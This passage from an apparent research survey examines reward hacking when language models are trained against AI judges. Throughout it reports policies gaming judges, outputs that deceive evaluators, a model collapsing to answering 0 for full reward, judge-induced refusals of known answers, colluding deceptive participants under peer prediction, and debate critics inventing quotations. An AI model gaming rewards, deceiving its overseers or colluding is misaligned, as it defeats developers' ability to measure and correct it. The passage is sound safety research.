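| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5B | 0.842 | 28% | 76% | 44 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.5B | 0.829 | 27% | 89% | 25 |
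| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.5B | 0.808 | 36% | 78% | 37 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.5B | 0.740 | 45% | 99% | 19 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.5B | 0.702 | 55% | 99% | 30 |

Judges with a higher AUC generally accepted fewer wrong answers in the end. Across the 12 pairings, the rank correlation between a judge's AUC and the eventual rise in its false-positive rate was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. The correlation between the judge's lead over the policy and that rise was −0.30, with an interval that included zero. The 3B judge had a larger lead over the 0.5B policy than the 7B judge had over the 1.5B policy, yet it reached the halfway point 3.5 times sooner, the opposite of what we would expect if a larger lead protected the judge.

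However, the 12 pairings can't distinguish between the two explanations. Wang calculated the lead by comparing the judge's AUC with the policy's initial accuracy. With only two policies, the lead is the judge's AUC on a different scale, minus one of two constants. The lead and the AUC therefore rise and fall together, and the difference between their correlations could be zero. The pairings also share judges and policies, so they provide less evidence than 12 separate experiments.

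The design also leaves out the most important case, where the policy is clearly stronger than the judge. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it was about equally able, solving 58.5% of the problems compared with the policy's 61%.

The judges' approval was a poor guide to learning. It rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it, but no pairing's average accuracy rose more than 4 points above its starting level. With the weakest judges, accuracy collapsed, in one case from 33% to 2%. In a typical failure, the 1.5B policy worked out every intermediate number correctly and then added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41. The 7B judge scored this solution 0.82 out of 1.

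As a control, Wang repeated the training with the true answers as the reward. The 1.5B policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so the judges' rewards explain its earlier lack of progress. The 0.5B policy gained only 2.2 points, which could be chance, so its training may have been too short for it to learn much from any reward.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from larger policies. The researchers trained models to answer medical and science questions. A judge marked which criteria on a list each answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. The researchers then gave the same answers and criteria to three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. At intervals during training, they took the criteria that the training judge had just started to mark as met and counted how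 many of them all three stronger models marked as unmet.

With GPT-4o-mini as the medical judge, this share rose from 39% to 65%. The starting share and the rise of about 25 points were similar for policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. With GPT-OSS-120B, a better judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21% and showed no upward trend. Changing the judge therefore made far more difference than making the policy over four times larger, which fits the view that the judge's own ability matters most. But size isn't the same as ability. The three models that provided the standard are also judges and may share some of the training judge's mistakes, in which case the true figures are higher.

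The two training judges made the same kinds of mistake, although GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for points an answer implied but never stated, and accepted passages on the right topic that didn't make the required point. Each kind accounted for roughly a third of the errors.

A better judge also couldn't make up for an incomplete list of criteria. Even when GPT-OSS-120B was the judge during training, strong judges comparing the answers afterward preferred the trained model's if they had the list and the untrained model's if they didn't. The criteria mostly rewarded completeness, and training had made the answers more complete but less accurate and less concise.

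### When a stronger judge is fooled too

A better judge can miss the problem entirely when it is used to check another judge's work. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-OSS-120B as what they called a gold-standard judge. They trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores, trained policy models to satisfy the smaller judges, and then had the gold-standard judge score the results. Some smaller judges gave a score from 0 to 9 immediately, while others learned from the gold-standard judge's written reasoning and reasoned before scoring.

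Most of the policies trained against judges that didn't reason eventually got the top score from their judge, while their scores from the gold-standard judge fell. Larger judges, up to 14 billion parameters, only delayed this familiar failure.

With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold-standard scores kept rising as well, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps and then rapidly. But when the researchers read more than 100 outputs from a Llama-3.1-8B policy, they found that it had learned to deceive judges instead of doing what users asked, and that it did this in every example. The outputs also deceived GPT-4.1, even though it had different instructions and compared answers in pairs. On a popular creative-writing benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred them to another model's answers about 90% of the time, which put the small Llama model ahead of Gemini 2.5.

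A judge's accuracy on a fixed test didn't predict how well the policies trained with it would do. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the gold-standard judge, the 14B judge without reasoning scored 87.8 and the 4B reasoning judge scored 85.9, but the policies trained with the 4B judge scored much higher with the gold-standard judge. Another 4B reasoning judge, which hadn't learned from the gold-standard judge's reasoning, scored 85.1, but policies trained with it failed in the same way as those trained with non-reasoning judges.

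One possible reason is that a small judge that copies a larger one's reasoning also copies its weaknesses, so an output that fools one will fool the other. Liu and colleagues didn't test this, but if it is right, the judge used to evaluate a trained model should be as different as possible from the judge that provided the rewards. Even a different judge may not be enough, since GPT-4.1, the judge in a separate test with its own instructions, still preferred the deceptive answers.

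### What a policy learns from wrong rejections

Judges also reject right answers, and a model trained to satisfy them can learn from those mistakes too. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an answer the judge accepted, 0 for one it rejected, and 0.5 for "I don't know". Answering therefore had a higher expected reward than "I don't know" only if the judge was more likely than not to accept the answer.

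At its normal setting, the main judge, Qwen3.5-9B, accepted so many answers that the models learned to answer everything. Yue and Vance therefore made it strict enough to accept only 35% of the untrained model's answers. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B could name the capitals of 187 former states, such as Yugoslavia and the Ottoman Empire. After training with the strict judge, it responded "I don't know" for 98% of them, though it still answered almost all the questions about present-day countries.

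None of those questions had appeared in training. Of the 750 training questions, only 12 were about former states whose capitals the model got right, and the judge rejected 11 of those answers. The strict setting required a 98% chance that an answer was correct, so the judge rejected Rome as the capital of the Roman Republic after rating it at 96%.

To test whether these few verdicts were the cause, Yue and Vance copied another judge's rejections and changed only the verdicts on the 12 answers. Llama refused to give 31% of the capitals it had known when none of the 12 were rejected, 85% when four were, and 97% when all 12 were. The knowledge was still there. When the researchers prevented the model from saying "I don't know", it gave the right answer for about 94% of the capitals it had refused to give.

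A developer who tracked accuracy and the overall refusal rate wouldn't have noticed the loss. Models trained with equally strict but random rejections refused 26.6 known answers per 100 new questions, and those trained with judges refused 25.5, so the judges changed which questions the models refused rather than how many. A majority vote of five judges didn't prevent the loss. It rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 answers, and the two models trained on its verdicts refused 85% and 95% of the capitals they had known.

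Rewarding wrong answers had a much smaller effect. On the training questions, a judge accepted its student's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the difference was only 3 points. The student had mostly memorised wrong answers to particular questions.

This seems to contradict Zhou's results, where the policy also fooled the judge on new problems. The results may differ because a convincing way of setting out a calculation works on any problem, while a wrong capital for one country is no use for another. Yue and Vance did find that style carries over. In all eight of their runs, rewarding long answers led to longer answers on new questions. They also used a penalty that kept each model close to its untrained version, and many more answers changed without it.

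Their results suggest an inexpensive precaution, which is to have the judge score the answers that the untrained model gives consistently and count the rejections for each type of question before training begins. If the judge rejects most answers to one type of question, the model will probably stop answering questions of that type. Yue and Vance also got good results without a judge, by using the untrained model's most common answers as a fixed answer key. Models trained this way refused only 9% and 11% of the questions about capitals.

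### Predicting which flaw training will find

A developer would like to know before training which of a judge's flaws a policy will exploit. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, argue that this depends on how often the policy produces a certain kind of bad answer and how often the judge accepts it. Training can reinforce a bad answer only when the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. They call the product of the two rates the exposure.

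For example, a run might sample 256 answers at each step. If the policy produces one kind of bad answer 4% of the time and the judge accepts 20% of those, an average of about two such answers earn a reward at each step. If it produces another kind 1% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of those, the average is about 1.5. The first kind has the higher exposure, even though the judge is three times as likely to accept the second.

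Lyu and colleagues tested this with 14 known kinds of answer that contain no real solution but that some judges accept. In 12 of 36 training runs across seven judges, the model being trained exploited a flaw. The flaw it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest false-positive rate in only six. These judges accepted answers with no solution even though they could see the correct answer.

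The judge's general accuracy was again a poor predictor of whether the policy would exploit it. On hard problems, the policy exploited a judge with 97.9% general accuracy in all three runs, but exploited a related judge with 93.3% accuracy in only one. The more accurate judge marked ordinary answers better but was much more likely to accept some of the empty ones.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. GRPO, the training method, samples eight answers to each problem and compares each reward with the group's average. If the judge accepts a share *q* of the group, each accepted answer gets a boost of √(7(1 − *q*)/(8*q*)). This is about 1.9 when the judge accepts 20% of answers, as on the hard problems, and 0.7 when it accepts 64%, as on the easy ones. A bad answer that passes on a hard problem is often the only one in its group to pass, so training reinforces it much more strongly than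 it would on an easy problem. This is another reason to expect trouble when a policy works near the limit of its ability.

Fixing one flaw may only lead the policy to exploit another. In two runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked the kind of answer that had won before, and the policy began exploiting another kind only 10 to 20 steps later than it had begun exploiting the first. They recorded predictions before four such runs, and three were right.

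The method has only been shown to work under artificial conditions. The policy was a 1.5-billion-parameter model that almost never produced these answers (19 times in 174,760 attempts), so the researchers added them to its earlier training. Without this, no exploitation occurred within 300 steps. Exposure can also rank only flaws somebody has already listed. It would not have revealed the deceptive outputs in Liu and colleagues' experiment, which became effective only after hundreds of steps.

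Other attempts at prediction have been less successful or are at an earlier stage. Zhou suggests multiplying a judge's false-positive rate by the policy's error rate, which correctly ranked the settings in that study by severity. Wang chose a different measure after comparing several on eight pairings, then tested it on three new judges. It ordered two of the three pairs of judges correctly. AUC ordered all three correctly, but a random ranking would also do so one time in six. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a controlled way to study the question, by giving judges known biases and observing how training exploits them.

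*SimHack* (2026) tries to predict when exploitation will start, defined as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled answers are reward hacks. The same starting policy reached that point at very different times depending on the rest of the training setup. A policy that rarely cheats before training may therefore learn to cheat quickly, and testing the policy alone won't show whether it will.

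## What happens to agreement when models are rewarded for agreeing?

A developer with no answer key and no trustworthy judge can still train a model by rewarding the answer it gives most often. Because the reward depends only on how common an answer is, training can make a wrong answer more common.

Test-time reinforcement learning, a method introduced in 2025, rewards a model for agreeing with itself. The model trains on questions without answer keys. It writes perhaps 64 solutions to each question, and software treats the most common final answer as correct. Solutions that end in that answer get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. After each update, the model writes new solutions and the software picks the most common answer again.

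### Why a wrong majority grows

Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer to a question 60% of the time and the correct answer 40% of the time. With ties broken at random, the wrong answer wins a vote among eight samples 71% of the time and a vote among 64 samples about 95% of the time. This is Condorcet's argument in reverse, since more votes make the majority more reliably wrong. When the model is rewarded for agreeing with the majority, each win also makes the wrong answer more common, and so more likely to win the next vote. Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) describe this loop in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* and warn that self-correction becomes harder once a model has settled on the wrong answer.

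Mehrish and Vascon (2026) point out in *CoRE* that a wrong vote does less damage when the wrong answers differ from one another. Suppose four of 16 solutions share a wrong answer, two are right, and the other ten each have a different wrong answer. The vote picks the shared wrong answer, but ten of the 14 wrong solutions still correctly earn nothing. If 11 solutions share a wrong answer and five are right, every solution gets the opposite of the reward it should.

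When the majority answer to a question is wrong, every right solution earns 0, so the reward can't favour the right answer even if the mistakes are scattered. The majority answer can become right only if a later sample contains more right answers by chance, or if training on other questions improves the model.

The easiest way for a model to earn a reward for agreement is to give the same answer to every question. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, warned that a model could satisfy a majority vote by answering "0" to every mathematics problem. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, saw this happen when they rewarded Qwen2.5-3B for matching its own majority answer on science questions. Its accuracy rose at first, then collapsed after about 500 training steps. By step 846, the model was giving 0 as its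 final answer to every question and earning full reward.

The model could still reason correctly about science problems even when its final answer was wrong. On a question about how much sugar to dissolve in 100 grams of water to reach a certain concentration, its reasoning reached the right answer, 68.4 grams, but it gave 0 as its final answer. On another question, about the top speed of a wheel, it derived the right formula and then answered 0 again.

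Once all the solutions agree, every solution earns 1 and none beats the group's average, so the reward no longer changes the model. An honest model whose most common answer makes up 30% of its solutions has an average reward of 0.3, compared with 1 for the model that always answers 0.

### When does training on the vote help?

Training on the vote still often raises accuracy. Mehrish and Vascon measured an average gain of 20.4 percentage points across 42 combinations of model and benchmark. In Liao and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 32.7% to 73.0% on MATH-500.

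Much of that gain probably came from the model making better use of what it already knew. When Liao and colleagues trained the same model on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 instead, it still reached 65.5% on MATH-500. A model can't learn much mathematics from 30 problems without answers, but it may learn to finish its solution and state the answer clearly.

Training on true answers works much better than training on votes. In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B both ways. Its average score on three mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.2% to 51.6% with votes and to 78.7% with true answers. The 78.7% is inflated because the model had trained on the answers to the test problems. On AIME 2024, the model's agreement with itself rose much faster with votes than with true answers. Accuracy levelled off at around step 125, soon after agreement reached its ceiling.

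Rahman and colleagues got worse results than Mehrish and Vascon. Of the models they tested, only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which has extra mathematical training, improved with majority votes and kept the improvement. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct earned increasing reward in mathematics while its accuracy fell. Rahman and colleagues trained on one set of problems and tested on others. They had also removed the problems that a model always or never solved, so their training problems may have had fewer reliable majorities.

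Whether training a model on its own majority votes helps can depend on what the model learned beforehand. Rahman and colleagues first trained the base version of Llama 3.2 3B on solutions to 43,500 mathematics problems. The model then improved from training on its majority votes only if those solutions had included the full reasoning. More general training on mathematical text increased the benefit but couldn't replace the worked reasoning.

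More elaborate ways of counting votes have added little. Mehrish and Vascon's method selects a group of solutions that reach the same answer with similar reasoning and high confidence, even if another answer has more votes. It raised the average gain from 20.4 to 21.7 points. By their formula, when confidence is equal, eight right solutions can beat 24 that share a wrong answer only if the right ones are 3.3 times as similar to each other as the wrong ones are. This threshold falls if the model is more confident in the right solutions and rises if it is more confident in the wrong ones. Yang and colleagues combined confidence weighting with a penalty for giving too few different answers, and one version raised the average score from 51.6% to 53.3%.

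### An early race between two answers

In *The Race Is Decided Early!*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied how a model settles on one answer. They trained three models on multiple-choice questions with ten options and counted a question as decided when one option reached a probability of 95%. In the runs that continued after this point, the leading option kept its lead on all 1,792 decided questions.

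The winner is decided much earlier, when two answers are close and a few lucky samples can put either ahead. If each answer's probability could change separately, the runner-up would win about as often as random noise exceeds the leader's initial advantage. The noise follows a bell curve, so the runner-up would win 31% of the time if the advantage were half the noise's standard deviation and 2% of the time if it were twice the standard deviation. Larger training steps increase the noise, which gives the runner-up a better chance.

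In a real network, an update that makes one answer less likely also changes the probabilities of the others, because they all depend on the same parameters. These changes affect the two leading answers unequally, so the second most likely answer may even have the better chance of winning. Hwang and colleagues measured these effects before training and simulated how the two answers would compete. Their simulation predicted the winners better than a statistical model they had fitted to the actual results.

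Training on many questions together also makes the answer that was ahead at the start less likely to win. It won 68% of the time in sets of 64 questions, compared with 83% when each question had its own training run. A developer could use such a simulation to find the close questions in advance and pay people to answer them. But the models only had to choose a letter, and the method may not work as well when a model writes a long solution first.

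### Checking the votes with tools

Liao and colleagues gave extra votes to solutions that passed a check. A language model turned each solution's calculations into a short Python program and ran it. If the program's result matched the solution's answer, the solution counted as five votes instead of one. A right answer reached by four solutions, three of which passed, would therefore get 16 votes and beat a wrong answer reached by ten solutions that hadn't passed.

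This beat plain voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, but each model's average advantage was only 1.5 to 2.9 points. One reason is that the check was unreliable. Its verdicts were right 73–75% of the time, and it passed only 41–59% of correct solutions, so discarding every solution that failed worked less well than giving extra votes to those that passed. The program also follows the solution's own steps, so it can catch bad arithmetic but may pass a solution based on a misreading of the question.

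The advantage was much larger with a better check. For logic puzzles in which some characters always tell the truth and others always lie, a language model translated each puzzle into formal constraints, and a standard solver tested whether the proposed answer satisfied them. Plain voting lowered accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%, while voting with the solver's help raised it to 78.5%.

Tools helped only when they supplied evidence about a finished solution. When Liao and colleagues let the model being trained run code itself and then took an ordinary majority vote, the model did worse than it did without tools. A checking model with only 0.5 billion parameters wrote such poor code that its verdicts made the vote less stable.

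### Fixing the vote before training

A developer can also take the vote once, before training, and use the result as an answer key. Answering 0 to every question then earns a reward only where the key's answer is 0. Yue and Vance's models did well with a fixed key like this.

The key still contains mistakes, though, and the model can learn them. Rahman and colleagues tested something similar by replacing some of the correct answers in a key with the model's most common wrong answers. With up to 30% of the answers replaced, most models learned almost as well as with a perfect key. The Qwen models could tolerate 70% in mathematics and science, while the Llama models got worse at 50%. But the rest of each key was correct, which isn't guaranteed when the answers come from a real vote.

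A fixed key also can't improve. If training on easy questions teaches a model to solve harder ones, a new vote may find right answers that the old one missed. Taking a new vote at every step makes use of this improvement but also allows the collapse to 0. Neither study trained the same model with both kinds of vote, so it isn't clear how much using a fixed key reduces accuracy.

### Dishonest and copied voters

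Using several models makes it harder for any one of them to control the vote, provided that most of the others are honest and right. Suppose nine models vote on a yes/no question, and each honest model is independently right 80% of the time. If all nine are honest, the majority is right 98% of the time. This falls to 85% if two of them always vote for the wrong answer, 66% if three do, and 33% if four do, even though the honest models still outnumber the dishonest ones. A majority vote can withstand just under half of the voters being dishonest only if the honest ones never make mistakes.

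Agreement is harder to secure when no trusted program collects the votes and participants have to exchange messages that may arrive late. A dishonest participant can then tell different participants different things. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (Xu, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) applies a classic result from computer science here. To tolerate *f* dishonest participants, a group needs at least 3*f* + 1 members, so four can tolerate one and ten can tolerate three. A decision in a group of 3*f* + 1 requires 2*f* + 1 signatures. Any two sets of that size share at least *f* + 1 members, at least one of whom is honest. Two conflicting decisions would both need that member's signature, and an honest member won't sign both. This ensures that the group reaches a single decision, but the decision can still be wrong.

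Copied votes make the majority less reliable even if nobody is dishonest. If five of the nine votes come from copies of one model that always give the same answer, the majority always matches that model's answer and is right only as often as the model is, 80% of the time. With three copies and six independent models, the majority is right 93% of the time.

Several models from one developer fall between copies and independent voters. Earlier studies found that their ordinary mistakes are often not much more alike than those of models from different companies. But a developer may train all its models with the same reward, and if that reward has a flaw, they may all learn to exploit it in the same way. The developer may also benefit if its models approve each other's work. If three of five voters come from one company, a single change to its training could decide the vote. It is therefore safer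 to count a company's models as one vote when the company has a stake in the result, even if their past errors look fairly independent.

### Rewarding answers that help predict other answers

Economists have long studied how to reward honest answers when nobody can check them. Drazen Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data*, proposed rewarding answers that turn out to be more common than people forecast, the same test that Denisov-Blanch and colleagues used to pick a winning answer. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser (2005), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, proposed peer prediction, which rewards a person's report for how well it helps predict somebody else's report, rather than for matching it.

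Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied peer prediction to language models. Some models, the participants, answer a question. Another model, the expert, estimates how likely one participant's answer is, first without seeing another participant's answer and then after seeing it. The answer that the expert was shown earns:

score = log P(other's answer given this one) − log P(other's answer)

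Suppose the expert initially gives the other answer a probability of 0.5. An informative answer that raises this to 0.8 earns log(0.8/0.5), or 0.47 using natural logarithms. An empty answer, such as "it depends", leaves the probability at 0.5 and earns 0. If two participants have secretly agreed to give the same answer and the expert has learned that their answers always match, seeing one answer raises the probability of the other to 1, which earns 0.69.

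The coordinated pair's advantage is even larger once the expert's errors are counted. If an honest answer makes the expert 80% sure of the other answer, the expert is wrong 20% of the time, and the honest answer then scores log(0.2/0.5), or −0.92. Its average score is therefore 0.19, while the coordinated pair scores 0.69 every time.

Always giving the same answer earns no reward, however. If two models answer 0 to everything, an expert that has seen some of their earlier answers will already expect 0, so seeing one of the answers adds no information and both models score 0. To earn 0.69, the pair has to vary its answers in a way the expert can't predict.

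Unlike a vote, peer prediction can reward an honest minority. Suppose 70% of models think that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and 30% know that it is Harrisburg. A model that knows the answer expects another model to say Philadelphia 60% of the time and Harrisburg 40% of the time. If it were rewarded for matching, it would do better to say Philadelphia. Under peer prediction, if the expert that predicts the other model's answer knows all these probabilities, the model's average reward is 0.02 for saying Harrisburg and −0.03 for saying Philadelphia. Harrisburg does better because it raises the expert's estimate of the chance that the other model will also say Harrisburg, from 30% to 40%.

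### What happened with language models

Qiu and colleagues compared peer prediction with ordinary judge models. The participants were copies of one model, some told to answer honestly and others told to give false but convincing answers. When the participants were 5 to 20 times the judge's size, the judge did worse than guessing at telling the two groups apart. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the size of the expert model.

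In these tests, the method worked better as the gap in size between the models grew. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a strong expert can work out the answer alone, so another model's answer barely changes its prediction. A weak expert relies on the answer it is shown, so an honest answer helps it a lot and a deceptive one misleads it badly. They saw the same pattern with a model that had learned to mislead people during ordinary training on human feedback.

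The scores are too noisy to rely on for any single question. When Qiu and colleagues paired an honest copy of a model with a deceptive one, the honest copy scored higher on 44–81% of questions, depending on the models. Model size didn't explain all of the variation. The best result came from a 7-billion-parameter expert with 1.5-billion-parameter participants.

Detecting deception is also different from detecting mistakes. In another test, the researchers compared the scores with whether each answer was right:

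| Size of expert or judge | 135M | 360M | 0.5B | 1B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of peer prediction with correctness | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.05 | −0.04 | −0.16 |
| Correlation of judge's score with correctness | 0.04 | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.24 |

Correlations with a right-or-wrong label tend to be low, so the pattern matters more than the exact figures. With the two largest experts, peer prediction gave slightly higher scores to wrong answers, while judges improved with size. A developer worried about ordinary mistakes would do better to use a judge, if a capable one is available. When the researchers averaged scores and accuracy within narrower topics, the correlation ranged from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

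Peer prediction also worked as a source of training rewards. Qiu and colleagues first trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers, teaching it to prefer the one with the higher peer-prediction score. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Rewards from a 7-billion-parameter judge restored less. But the scored answers came from a group in which three of the four participants were honest.

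### What the guarantee assumes

Qiu and colleagues also present a theorem, adapted from earlier work, that no participant can raise its expected score by lying if all the other participants and the experts are honest. Other stable arrangements may exist, but none gives anyone a higher expected score. "Honest" here means that a model reports the answer it arrived at, which can still be wrong.

The theorem assumes that participants and experts all have the same beliefs about how likely each combination of answers is. Real models differ in their training and beliefs. A second theorem relaxes this assumption if the groups of participants and experts are both large and diverse. The required size depends on how much beliefs vary and how much a participant could still gain by lying.

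The theorem can require very large numbers of participants and experts. Suppose that two models' probabilities for the same answer differ by a factor of at most 2.7, and that seeing one answer changes the probability of another by at most the same factor. For a four-option question, the formula then requires about 1,500 participants and 1,500 experts to guarantee with 95% probability that lying gains no more than 0.1 on average. A gain of 0.1 is already half of the honest average in the worked example. For free text of up to about 1,000 characters, the same assumptions lead to about 1.6 million of each. The experiments suggest that smaller groups sometimes work well, but the theorem doesn't explain why four participants and one expert should be enough.

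Both theorems assume that only one participant changes its behaviour at a time and that each participant's answer depends only on its private beliefs. A secret agreement breaks both assumptions, so the coordinated pair's 0.69 doesn't contradict the theorems. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that preventing collusion remains unsolved.

One test varied how many of the four participants were deceptive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once at least two participants were deceptive. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest answers still scored higher when two were deceptive, but the results were mixed when three were. The deceptive models were told to deceive but had no plan for coordinating their answers, so the test provides little evidence about models that have learned to work together.

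The rule also can't distinguish an honest group from one that lies consistently. If every participant swaps "yes" and "no", one participant's "yes" is just as useful for predicting another's "yes" as before. As long as the expert understands the code, the example still gives 0.47 for an informative answer and 0.19 on average. The theorem's proof implies the same for any relabelling that gives each answer its own new label, because the answers still carry the same information about each other.

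In practice, the expert's ordinary understanding of language may prevent participants from swapping "yes" and "no". If the expert takes "yes" to mean yes and only one participant swaps its answers, that participant's average score in the example falls from 0.19 to −0.64. But the expert also sees both participants' answers to three earlier questions so that it can learn how they tend to respond, and it might learn the swapped meanings from those. A few questions with known answers would expose the swap, but using them would bring back an outside check.

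Training could produce this kind of coordination even if no model plans it. If the participants are copies of the model in training, each update changes all of them together, but the theorem covers only the case where one participant changes alone. Qiu and colleagues' training experiment didn't test this. They scored all the pairs of answers before training started, so the model could learn from the scores but couldn't change them.

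## Can rules about who checks what make a weak verifier hold up?

If a developer has to train a model that is already better at the task than any available judge, they can still change what the judge reads and send some claims to a slower, more expensive check. Researchers have tried one such arrangement, debate, in full training runs. In a debate, a second model is rewarded for finding fault with the first model's answer.

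### Rewarding a critic for objecting

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash family on competition-style mathematics. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, means training on a judge model's verdicts. The judge here was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training and could solve 66.7% of the held-out problems itself. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon overtook it, so the experiment covers a case missing from Wang's pairings, in which the trained model is clearly stronger than its judge.

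Each debate has a generator, which writes a solution, and a critic, which reads the problem and the solution and writes a critique. One model plays both parts with different instructions. The judge then votes eight times on whether the solution's final answer is right. The generator's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic gets the rest, so the critic can gain only at the generator's expense. The critic loses some of its reward if its critique runs over a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words.

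| Source of the generator's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy fell as the judge became less reliable |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | Accuracy held, and the judge stayed reliable for much longer |
| True answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and true answers. The 2-point lead is less certain than the reported 99.87% probability suggests, because that calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The 45% figure also depends on a single training run with true answers.

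The results after the peak are more useful, because someone without an answer key can't see when accuracy is highest and may train well past that point. With the judge alone, accuracy would have suffered. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial, while the generator filled its solutions with text meant to persuade the judge. With a critic, the judge kept working through the mathematics step by step.

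Training did not make the critic honest. Its usual instructions were to confirm correct solutions, and early on it often conceded that a solution was correct. By the end it rarely did, because conceding reduced its reward. It behaved the same way when instructed instead to present the strongest case against the solution. Some of its objections identified steps that the generator had skipped, and others were quibbles about the wording of the problem, which rarely won a majority of the judge's votes.

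### When the critic exploits the judge

A critic has as much to gain from misleading the judge as a generator does. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer, and the critic soon won on almost every problem because the judge tended to favour longer text. A judge that rejects nearly everything has a discrimination close to zero, so the generator can't learn much from it. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably end this way unless the developer restricts the players.

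Ordinary tests might not have predicted this. Norman and colleagues found almost no bias towards longer answers in 21 judges, though they used different tasks and no model had trained to exploit those judges.

Word limits prevented the takeover, but a subtle mistake may take more than 150 words to explain. At that limit, the critic was already using bold text and emphatic language and sometimes dominated the debate. The researchers could also confirm that the limits worked by using an answer key, which a developer wouldn't have for the tasks where debate is most needed, such as judging open-ended research.

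Kenton and colleagues describe a similar, concurrent 2026 experiment in which the critic did learn to exploit the judge by raising spurious objections. They suggest this happened because the other team's problems were too easy, but nobody has tested that explanation. The starting model could already solve most of the problems, which may be why that team limited its reasoning to 768 tokens.

The generator's accuracy still rose in the concurrent experiment. This is possible because training depends on which answers do better than others, not on how many the judge accepts. Even if a hostile critic makes the judge far too strict, so that every solution is less likely to pass, the generator can keep learning as long as correct solutions pass more often than incorrect ones.

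Kenton and colleagues found something similar when they weakened their own judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The critic made up quotations and falsely claimed that the generator had misread problems, and the judge often accepted these claims. Even so, the weakened judge was more reliable with a critic than without one, and more reliable still when the generator could reply. The reply brought its accuracy nearly to the level the ordinary judge reached with a critic and no reply, but it didn't help the ordinary judge.

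Some changes to the procedure made results worse. When the judge compared two solutions instead of assessing one, the generator learned to exploit the judge faster. Breaking solutions into short numbered steps was meant to make them easier to check, but it lowered peak accuracy and made the later decline worse.

It isn't clear whether the critic has to learn alongside the generator. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, using a fixed critic worked no better than using none. They also cite a 2026 study in which critiques improved accuracy but optimising the critic added little. That study involved selecting the best of many sampled answers instead of training a model. A fixed critic may be good enough for selecting answers but fail against a generator that has adapted to it over a long training run.

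### When does a critique help at all?

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied critiques without any training. A strong model wrote a solution and argued for it, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was right. In the debate version, a second copy of the strong model agreed or disagreed with the solution and gave reasons. Unlike Kenton's critic, this copy was not rewarded for disagreeing.

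The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 abstract visual puzzles. The judge's score was the average of two F1 scores, one for identifying right answers and one for identifying wrong ones.

| Strong model (share of tasks it solves) | Judge (share of tasks it solves) | Task | Gain from the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Programming | 14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | Programming | 1.4 points (could be chance) |
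| Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | Programming | −0.2 points (could be chance) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | Puzzles | 14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (61%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (29%) | Puzzles | 15.7 points |

The gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In the three pairings where the critic helped, the judge's false-positive rate fell by 7 to 10 points, and the judge rejected about as many right answers as before.

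The critic helped in the pairing where it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the other two pairings, the critic and the judge were about equally good at this. A large difference in problem-solving ability wasn't enough. The models in the third row were 13 points apart and gained nothing, while those in the first row gained despite being only 9 points apart.

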